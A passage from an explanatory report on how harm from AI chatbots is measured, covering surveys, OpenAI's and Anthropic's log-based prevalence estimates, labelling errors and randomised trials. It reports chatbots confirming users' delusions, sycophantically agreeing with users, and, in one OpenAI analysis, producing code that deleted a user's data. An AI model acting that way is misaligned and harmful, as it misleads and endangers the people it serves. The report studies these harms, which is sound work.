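The two-point gap for relationships is too small to show that more users are hurt than helped. The question also has no recall window and no measure of severity beyond "a little" and "a lot". A husband whose wife complains that he is always on his phone could choose "hurts a little", and so could a man who has stopped seeing his friends. Respondents also have to judge what caused any change in their relationships and weigh good effects against bad ones.

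The change to "Do you ever use" also means that someone who gave up chatbots after a frightening experience now counts as a non-user, and Pew asked only users whether chatbots help or hurt. It did ask non-users why they stay away, but the five reasons it offered were lack of interest, not knowing how, privacy, inaccuracy and fear of other people's judgement, so former users could not report a bad experience. The 15% could therefore miss some of the people whom chatbots hurt most, though we can't tell from the survey how many.

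A second Pew survey, in June 2026, produced a larger figure, but it measures opinions about other people rather than a rate of harm. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 39% of 3,488 adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. Many who held this view have probably never used a chatbot, and news reports of suicides may have shaped their answers. Meta's TRIPS survey separated such impressions from experience.

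CDT's question about studies is the only item in the table that asks about a specific bad consequence within a fixed recall window. It covers students who had used a chatbot "so much for personal reasons" that their studies suffered. The 16% who said yes present the same base problem, because they include students who only knew someone this had happened to. If each student could answer for 50 acquaintances, a true rate of about 0.3% would be enough to produce that figure.

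None of these surveys asked people whether a chatbot had caused them a particular injury, loss or period of distress within a stated time.

### Why researchers asked about use

Most of the surveys had a purpose other than measuring harm, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of questions about it as a failure. Pew has tracked Americans' awareness of AI since 2022, and a question on use suits that purpose. CDT's series began in 2020 and also covers student privacy and school monitoring software. A new question about harm in either series would have had to compete for space with questions that already had trend data.

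The first surveys also had to be quick. Pew collected its answers in a week. Robb and Mann took two weeks, using a probability sample from an omnibus survey, in which several clients share one questionnaire. A careful study of harm would have needed long follow-up questions and a far larger sample, and the products would have changed by the time it appeared. Even an imperfect estimate of how many teenagers turn to chatbots when upset was more useful to a school counsellor than no estimate. McBain and colleagues could describe theirs in 2025 as the first nationally representative survey of young Americans on this subject.

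Any estimate of harm also has to start with how many people use chatbots. If 4% of adults say they use chatbots for companionship, at most 4% can currently be suffering harm from that use, apart from people who have stopped or did not admit to it. Companies can count conversations in their own logs, but they can't tell from those logs how many people in the country never use the product.

The "you or a friend" wording can't give a percentage of students, but it does have an advantage. A teenager may be willing to reveal that someone in a group of friends has a chatbot boyfriend, but not to say who. That answer may be enough for a head teacher deciding whether to raise the subject in class.

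These researchers also published the question wording, denominators and sample counts that nearly every correction above relies on. By contrast, outsiders could correct Instagram's figures only after its internal slides became public. Future rounds of these surveys may be even more useful if the questions stay the same. Common Sense Media (2026) has started an annual survey of children aged 9 to 17. In the first round, 86% of the 1,204 children used AI.

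### The figures reach legislators

Written testimony to the US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and education, cites Laird and colleagues' survey for the claim that about 86% of students are using generative AI "in their schoolwork". In the survey, 86% of students had used AI for any reason, and 50% had used it for school.

JCOTS's report contains several such figures. Virginia's legislature had referred two chatbot bills to the commission for study, and in August 2026 the commission recommended reintroducing legislation. Its report cites Pew as finding that 14% of adults use chatbots "for companionship or emotional support". Pew's figures were 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, so the commission's staff apparently added them. Adding them is correct only if nobody uses chatbots for both. If everyone who uses them for companionship also uses them for emotional support,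 the combined figure is 10%, and the true figure is probably much closer to 10% than to 14%.

The same sentence of the report adds that around a third of respondents to a British government survey had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Pew's question had no time limit, so the recall window can't explain why its figure is so much lower. Differences in the countries, the samples and the meaning of "emotional support" might explain the gap. The report gives both results without comment.

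In its section on minors, the report repeats Common Sense Media's 72% without mentioning that the survey's definition included ChatGPT. It also quotes RAND's 13.1% for "American youth" and notes the higher rate among those 18 and older, but omits the rate for minors, which the RAND data imply is about 8%.

Correcting these numbers would not weaken the commission's case much, because the case relies mainly on documented suicides and delusions among individual users. The commission states that researchers have not yet established how chatbots affect the population as a whole, and it recommends that the law require chatbot companies to disclose more of what they know.

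## Estimates of harm from chatbot companies' own logs

Chatbot companies store their users' conversations, so they can look for signs of trouble without surveying users. A log-based estimate is a rate that researchers obtain by classifying these conversations. The most detailed estimates come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To estimate harm from a company's logs, researchers draw a sample of conversations and define the category they want to count. A language model labels each conversation, because people can't read millions of them, and people check some of the labels. The researchers then divide the number of flagged cases by the number of conversations, messages or users. The definition corresponds to a survey question, and the model's label corresponds to the respondent's answer.

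### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives rates for three kinds of conversation.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

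The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* put weekly ChatGPT users at more than one billion. If the 2025 rates still held, 0.15% of users would be about 1.5 million people a week. However, OpenAI called the rates initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly affect the results.

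OpenAI's newer figures mostly measure how its models respond or how long people use them. In a 2026 post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Its first report on teenagers, published that October, put their average use at under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% using ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). A few teenagers can still use it very heavily when the average is that low, and neither figure measures what they talked about.

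OpenAI also announced that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The company offered this as evidence that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random group.

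### Anthropic's study of "disempowerment"

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse able to run their own life: by distorting their beliefs, by replacing their moral judgement, or by taking over decisions that depend on their values. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these approximate rates per conversation:

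| Potential for... | Example of a mild case | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
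| Action distortion | The user asks "should I send this now?" | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The mild category is so broad that it can include someone who asks whether to send a text message now or later. Its rates of 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations are therefore of little use as measures of harm.

Even the severe rates measure only the potential for harm. Anthropic states that it could not directly confirm harm from snapshots of conversations, and that it looked for conversations that could lead to harm. Futurism nevertheless introduced the 1 in 1,300 figure as showing "just how widespread the issue really is", right after describing breaks with reality that had been linked to suicides and murder.

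Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm when they searched for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. Others had ended relationships or confronted people because of beliefs that Claude had encouraged. The researchers found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600).

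The researchers consider these rates a probable lower bound, since many people who regret following Claude's advice will never return to say so. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the labels against, so the number of false positives is also uncertain.

### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania (0.07%) is very close to Anthropic's for severe reality distortion (0.076%, or 1 in 1,300), but this is a coincidence because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI counted users whose messages suggested a mental health emergency, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude did something likely to distort the user's beliefs.

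The different bases alone would prevent a comparison. For example, a service might have 10,000 users in a week, each of whom has ten conversations of ten messages, and 15 of those users might show signs of a crisis.

| Where the signs appear | Share of users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one message each | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| Throughout one conversation each | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
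| Throughout every conversation | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

A company could truthfully publish any of these numbers, and a company that wanted to look safe would choose messages.

A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the product for. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where Sharma and colleagues found almost no potential for disempowerment. They found at least moderate potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If Anthropic moved all coding to a separate product, the rate of severe reality distortion would rise from 0.076% to about 0.13% without any change in users' experiences.

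OpenAI's weekly rates also can't be read as yearly rates. A weekly rate of 0.15% could mean a yearly rate as low as 0.15% or about 7.5%, depending on how often the same users are affected. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time, which a survey of strangers can't easily do. It would still need to state which users the yearly rate is a percentage of, because more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any one week.

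### Errors in the labels

When a category is rare, a labelling system that is nearly always right can still give a badly wrong rate. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flags 90% of them, or 630 people. The measured rate then depends on the system's specificity, the share of the other users it does not flag.

| Specificity | Users flagged by mistake | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
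|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 99% | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |

Ordinary spot checks can't distinguish the first row from the second. Even if reviewers read 3,000 conversations from unaffected users and found no mistaken flags, the true error rate could be as high as 0.1%. A more practical method is to check a random sample of the flagged cases to estimate the positive predictive value, and separately estimate the sensitivity, which is the share of true cases the system catches. Researchers can then multiply the measured rate by the positive predictive value and divide by the sensitivity.

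A measured rate of 0.15% implies a true rate of 0.10% if the positive predictive value is 50% and the sensitivity is 75%, but a true rate of 0.27% if they are 90% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it accepts some false positives to find more true cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. But it reports neither the positive predictive value nor the sensitivity, so outsiders can't correct the measured rate or tell whether OpenAI has already corrected it.

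Sharma and colleagues are more open about their errors. One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. The model's ratings matched that person's exactly 74% of the time and were one level away another 22% of the time.

Rating conversations one severity level too high or too low matters a great deal when severe cases are much rarer than moderate ones. Moderate action distortion is about 53 times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated 2% of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for the whole severe rate of 1 in 6,000. For reality distortion it would take about 19%, so the severe rate of 1 in 1,300 is less sensitive to such errors. Rating severe conversations as moderate would make the severe rates too low. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise.

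The first filter causes a smaller error. In a test on conversations that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe problems. Correcting for this would raise the severe reality distortion rate only from 0.076% to about 0.086%.

Reading the conversations makes some mistakes easier to understand. The researchers also measured "authority projection", in which a user treats Claude as a superior. In many of the flagged conversations, users instead made Claude call *them* "Master". Others contained code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

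### What a flagged conversation can show

Suppose a company's system flags a conversation for suicidal intent. The user may have already been in distress and come to the chatbot for help. The chatbot may have given an answer that made matters worse. The label may also be wrong, for example if the user is a novelist working on a scene.

OpenAI's rates mainly concern distress that users bring to ChatGPT or express while using it. Among a billion people, many would have suicidal thoughts in any week even if chatbots did not exist. The rates therefore indicate how many people ChatGPT could help or harm. This is useful for deciding how much effort to spend on its responses, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helps or harms people.

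Estimating how many answers were harmful requires a separate count, and OpenAI published only relative changes for real use. It estimated that an update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI published absolute scores for a test of difficult mental health conversations, in which the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns in a technical document that the error rates don't represent average use.

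Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they had sorted the responses into equal numbers of good and bad, they would have agreed half the time by chance.

OpenAI has also tried to find bad answers by using AI judges to look for conversations in which a user's mood worsened, and then to examine whether ChatGPT had contributed (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The cases ranged from cruel dating advice to code that deleted a user's data, and included a user annoyed by repeated offers of help. A worsening mood is therefore a good reason to review a conversation, but it would be a poor definition of harm.

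### What logs reveal and what they leave out

A search for worsening moods will miss people who are pleased with answers that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues found that users who gave feedback were more likely to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than of others. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. If a survey asked these people whether Claude had harmed them, many would sincerely say "no", but a researcher reading the conversation could see what had happened.

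Logs can also contain things that people have hidden from everyone they know. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. After she died, no survey could have interviewed her, and her family could not have reported thoughts they didn't know she had.

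However, a conversation rarely shows what happened afterward. A user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or come to serious harm. Someone who writes "I'll call my doctor" may never call. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so a person who sought reassurance in 40 short conversations could appear as 40 mild cases instead of one serious one.

A company's logs also cover only its own products. Fortune (2025) describes a man named Brooks who had no history of mental illness but became paranoid for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him break free of the paranoia, and that conversation would be in Google's logs.

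Claude's users may also differ from other chatbots' users. Tech Policy Press cites estimates of 18 million to 30 million Claude users, compared with more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and more than 750 million active users of Gemini. As an illustration of scale, Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. However, they expect rates to vary considerably between companies.

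Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The researchers found that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they had to use conversations on which users had given feedback, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. As Claude improved, fewer users may have complained about simple mistakes, which would increase the share of feedback on other conversations, including potentially disempowering ones.

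### Who decides what to count

A company can't report a problem it hasn't looked for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

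Companies also choose the definitions, as Meta does for content prevalence. Sharma and colleagues excluded users with malicious intentions, because Claude should not help them achieve their goals. That makes sense in a study of users' autonomy, but it leaves out conversations in which a chatbot helps someone harm another person. The team published its full labelling instructions, so anyone can see this choice and test other definitions. OpenAI described its categories but did not publish the detailed guides behind them.

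Outsiders can study some conversations without a company's permission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's complete ChatGPT history. McBain and colleagues, whose surveys produced the "one in eight" figure, have since studied mental health discussions in publicly available chatbot conversations. According to epocrates (2026), they called for standardised reporting so that researchers and regulators could compare chatbots and monitor changes. But one man's history can't provide a rate of harm, and people whose conversations become public may differ from other users.

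Outsiders can also create test cases and see whether a company's system detects them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. No alerts reached the parents' accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. 凤凰网 reports that Common Sense Media, the organisation behind the tests, answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts.

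Planted cases test sensitivity directly, because the testers know which cases the system should find. But a system for alerting parents may use a higher threshold than one for estimating prevalence, so these results can't be used to correct OpenAI's published rates.

Outsiders can do more when companies cooperate. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 versions of chatbot models, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Transluce released a dataset describing those real conversations and a template of its legal agreements with the companies.

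Transluce's study found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for some older models. Multiplying these percentages by OpenAI's 0.07% would not give the share of real users whom ChatGPT misleads, because Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult cases, and real people in a crisis may write very differently.

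To audit a company's prevalence estimates, independent reviewers would need to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, using definitions they had helped to write. They could then publish the error rates and report the results per user, per conversation and per message. Without such checks, a company under pressure could lower its published rate by narrowing a definition or raising a cut-off, and outsiders would not know.

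The main objection is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else and would reasonably not want strangers to read them. Anthropic's analysis system avoids much of this problem by giving researchers summaries of groups of conversations, but someone has to read some of the originals to measure its errors. The validation in *Who's in Charge?* used conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, which respects their choice but makes the sample less representative. Auditors could instead ask a random sample of users for permission and report how many refused.

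Governments can also demand information. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would not volunteer, but it is much harder to estimate a rate of harm when the company has already deleted the relevant conversations or never classified them.

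## Which chatbot harms people can report

Counting harms, whether from a survey or a company's logs, first requires a definition of a case. Research on bullying started from Olweus's criteria of intent, repetition and unequal power, none of which fits a chatbot well.

### What should count as a case

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant overnight. Intent doesn't help classify this answer, because the company presumably wanted a correct one and no survey respondent can say whether a language model intends anything. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that people can also use chatbots to spread misinformation on purpose, but the user usually can't tell from the text whether misinformation is deliberate.

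Repeated use of a chatbot is normal, because people go back every day by choice, and a single bad answer about an antidepressant can do damage. But some harms build up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Researchers should therefore record how long and how often someone has used a chatbot, but they shouldn't require a minimum of either to count a case.

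A user can close the chat window, but a bullied pupil can't shut out classmates that way. The closest equivalent to a bully's power is the user's trust in the chatbot or dependence on it. The company also has power over anyone who has become attached to its product. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a review of the research, describes users' grief, anger and distress when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, although nobody had sent them a hostile message.

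A survey definition could drop all three criteria. It would need an event (something the chatbot did, or a way the person used it), a consequence and a recall window. Choosing who judges whether the consequence was bad enough is harder, and there are three main candidates.

The company's rules are the easiest standard to apply to logs, because reviewers can check an answer against them without knowing anything about the user. But companies can relax their rules, as Meta did, and an answer can hurt someone without breaking any.

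Relying on users' own judgement of harm accounts for differences between people, since the same message can amuse one person and frighten another. But it misses harms that users don't know about.

Measured impairment means concrete losses such as missed work, failed exams or lost sleep. Vasiliu's tentative framework for problematic use includes it alongside failed attempts to cut down, reliance on the chatbot to manage mood, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. Impairment is easier to compare between people than distress, but it would leave out a 12-year-old who reads an unwanted sexual message, feels sick all evening and goes to school as usual.

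The most workable survey rule is probably to count a described event followed by a described consequence, such as following a chatbot's advice and losing money, and to report distress separately from impairment. Separate figures avoid combining a child's bad evening and an adult's lost job in one percentage. Breaches of company rules are better measured from logs, since few respondents know the rules.

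### Harms that people notice and harms that they miss

A survey can count only the harms that respondents know about and can report. The table sorts the main kinds of harm on that basis.

| Harm | Can the person report it? | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Distressing or unwanted sexual content | Usually | Survey |
| Money lost on bad advice | Usually, once the loss appears | Survey, checked against financial records |
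| False beliefs | Often not | Test of knowledge |
| Slow changes of opinion or preference | Rarely | Experiment |
| Dependence | Partly | Survey questions on specific behaviour, with usage logs |
| Delusion | Rarely while it lasts | Clinical records, relatives' reports and logs |
| Death | No | Official investigations, relatives' reports and logs |

Even the harms in the first two rows can go unreported. A teenager may be too embarrassed to mention a sexual conversation, and an investor who loses money on a chatbot's tip may blame the market.

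False beliefs are harder to count because the people who hold them don't know they are false. If a survey asks whether a chatbot has ever given wrong information, the people who answer "yes" are those who caught a mistake. Users who check everything would report more errors than trusting users, who are in more danger. A better method is to test people on facts that chatbots often get wrong, such as which medicines are unsafe together, and compare users with similar non-users. Even then, users could score lower because people who know less were more likely to ask a chatbot in the first place.

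People seldom remember exactly what they used to think, so detecting slow changes of opinion usually takes an experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that encouraged a relationship with the user to different degrees, and randomly assigned participants to them. After a month, people whose version encouraged a relationship more strongly were about 5 percentage points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Few participants would have reported this change as a harm, and whether it is one depends on one's view of AI consciousness.

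People can also like a chatbot that leaves them worse off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot (one that agreed with users and supported their views), a neutral one or a challenging one, or to use none, for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood than users of the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, most of these people, like the satisfied Claude users who had adopted false beliefs, would probably not have reported it as a harm.

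People may report some signs of dependence more accurately than others. They may know that they have tried and failed to cut down, but misjudge how much they use a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues checked self-reports against behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. The 44% who did so reported much more sadness when conversations ended than the others did (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale). Some may have said goodbye just to be polite, although people who had used a chatbot for a month were considerably more likely to do so than people who had used one only once.

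Clinical records are a better source on delusions than self-reports, because a person convinced of something false will usually defend it. But records contain only what clinicians ask about and patients disclose. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients disclose using a chatbot but not what they told it. It also stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and that the reported cases can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

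*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* shows how hard a single case can be to classify. The chatbot supported the patient's delusions, but the clinicians considered it one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. This patient would be included in a registry of every psychosis involving a chatbot, but not in one that required the chatbot to be the primary cause. The case report recommends asking patients which chatbots they use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. Relatives may be able to say when a patient's behaviour began to change, but they may know nothing about the conversations.

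A survey of users can't capture deaths, the most serious harm, because people who have died can't respond. To study a death, investigators can combine medical records, relatives' accounts and the person's chat history. But a chat history shows what the person read and wrote before dying. It doesn't show whether they would have lived without the chatbot.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or depressed, so a survey that finds more loneliness among heavy users can't show that chatbots made anyone lonely.

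Researchers who survey the same people twice can at least tell which problem came first. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents, 3,843 of whom answered a second survey a semester after the first. Those with anxiety or depression were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but AI dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that Character.AI users who used it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing about a year later. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they covered different people and kinds of use. Only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully replace answers from the 63% who left. A repeated survey also can't rule out a shared cause, such as a divorce that both lowers someone's wellbeing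 and leads them to use a chatbot for companionship.

Random assignment deals with this problem, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Researchers have now run several trials lasting weeks.

The best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed data from 981 of them. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

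Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. The most quoted finding is that heavier daily users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led some of them to talk for longer. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot for hours.

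Even the randomised comparisons can miss some harms. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and report that 2,539 people had enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed surveys or daily tasks, or who used the chatbot too little, so the results would have left out someone who stopped because the conversations were upsetting.

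There is a sign that these exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. At the start of the trial, 31.6% of the people analysed in the personal-topics group would choose AI to discuss personal issues, against 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Shi and colleagues allowed for these starting preferences and still found an effect of the topic. The share choosing AI rose to 43.2% in the personal group and hardly changed in the non-personal one. The share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group. (People could choose both.)

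Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots increased attachment but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The researchers also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. The researchers call this count of 23 people a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. The "harm" here is a pattern of ratings over four weeks, which a reader could easily mistake for an illness.

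The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, but the trial found no significant effect on mood or wider wellbeing.

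Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some who gave it up asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. Nobody would report getting a recipe from ChatGPT as a harm, but many small substitutions like this could add up to less contact with other people.

Participants in this trial knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The final survey was missing for 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who could not bear to stop never entered the trial. Participants who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which gives some reason to doubt that extra use caused the loneliness of heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

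| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and topic | Loneliness fell slightly, with no chatbot-free group for comparison |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmth of the chatbot, topic and memory | Warmth increased attachment, with no discernible effect on health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Lower social satisfaction with the sycophantic than the neutral chatbot |
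| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Less loneliness after 14 days, with no significant effect on mood |

These trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use has small average effects, and that the chatbot's design matters. But they can't measure rare, severe harms. If a month of use set off a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case (0.9999²⁰²⁸).

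### Asking about cause directly

Asking people "Did the chatbot make this worse?" would be much cheaper. This works when the chain of events is short. A man who was fined after following a chatbot's tax advice can trace the fine to the advice. The question is harder for a woman who has felt low all winter, because she has to imagine the same winter without the chatbot.

The deactivation trial shows how a person's own account and a measured effect can differ. Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. Of the responses, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. The measured reduction in loneliness was about 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). If the groups started out equally lonely and their scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the 14-day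 group would be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Both results could be accurate, because loneliness and social interaction are different and even a slight improvement counts towards the 41.5%. But there is no comparison figure, and some people in the one-day group may also have felt that their social lives had improved that fortnight.

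Asking people separately about their use and their wellbeing, repeatedly over time, doesn't require them to work out causes, but it still depends on accurate reports of use. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported spending significantly less time on AI than the other group. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records covered fewer people and only one product, so the self-reports may still be accurate, but the discrepancy is a reason to collect logs as well.

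### Whether to count benefits

A survey that asks only about harm could make chatbots look worse than they are, because some people benefit from them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger did. It also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion improved more than students without one. The choice of comparison also matters. In another experiment, daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

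A benefit to one user does not cancel a harm to another. If a chatbot comforts 50 lonely people and persuades one person to stop taking insulin, the average user is better off, but the person who stopped taking insulin is in hospital. An average effect of zero, like the one Kirk and colleagues found for warmth, could also occur if some people improved and others got worse.

A survey that asks only about harm is sound as a count of harm, just as a road casualty figure isn't wrong for leaving out safe journeys. It misleads when someone uses it to argue for a ban, because a ban would also remove the benefits. Surveys can avoid this by asking about harms and benefits in separate questions. Pew instead asked whether chatbots help or hurt, and allowed only one answer.

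### Scales of problematic use

Some researchers use a scale instead, adding up answers to several questions about loss of control, preoccupation and similar signs. Vasiliu found at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use and little research comparing them. The version of one six-item scale used in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* includes the statement "I tried to cut down on the use of [generative AI] without success."

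Several of these scales take their items from research on smartphone or social media addiction. Vasiliu warns that this can be circular, because questions modelled on addiction tend to produce results that look like addiction. For example, an item on one scale is whether people would feel anxious or uncomfortable without AI chatbots. A programmer with a deadline could agree because they need a chatbot for their work. Some scales also count using a chatbot to improve one's mood as a symptom, while a study of loneliness could count the same comfort as a benefit.

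Among the Chinese adolescents, 17% met the study's standard for AI dependence in the first survey and 24% in the second. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed "addictive patterns". The studies used different instruments, so their rates aren't comparable. Vasiliu also cites critics who doubt that chatbot addiction exists and see little convincing evidence of impairment.

Such rates depend heavily on the cut-off. The Compulsive Internet Use Scale, an older measure, runs from 0 to 56, and its creators proposed a cut-off of 28. *Effects of a Dance-Based Intervention on Affective States and Self-Esteem in Adolescents* lists two others, at least 18 and above 21. The cut-off of 18 has a sensitivity of 79.7% and a specificity of 79.4%. If 5% of adolescents had a problem, this cut-off would flag about 24% of all adolescents, and only about one in six of those flagged would actually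 have one.

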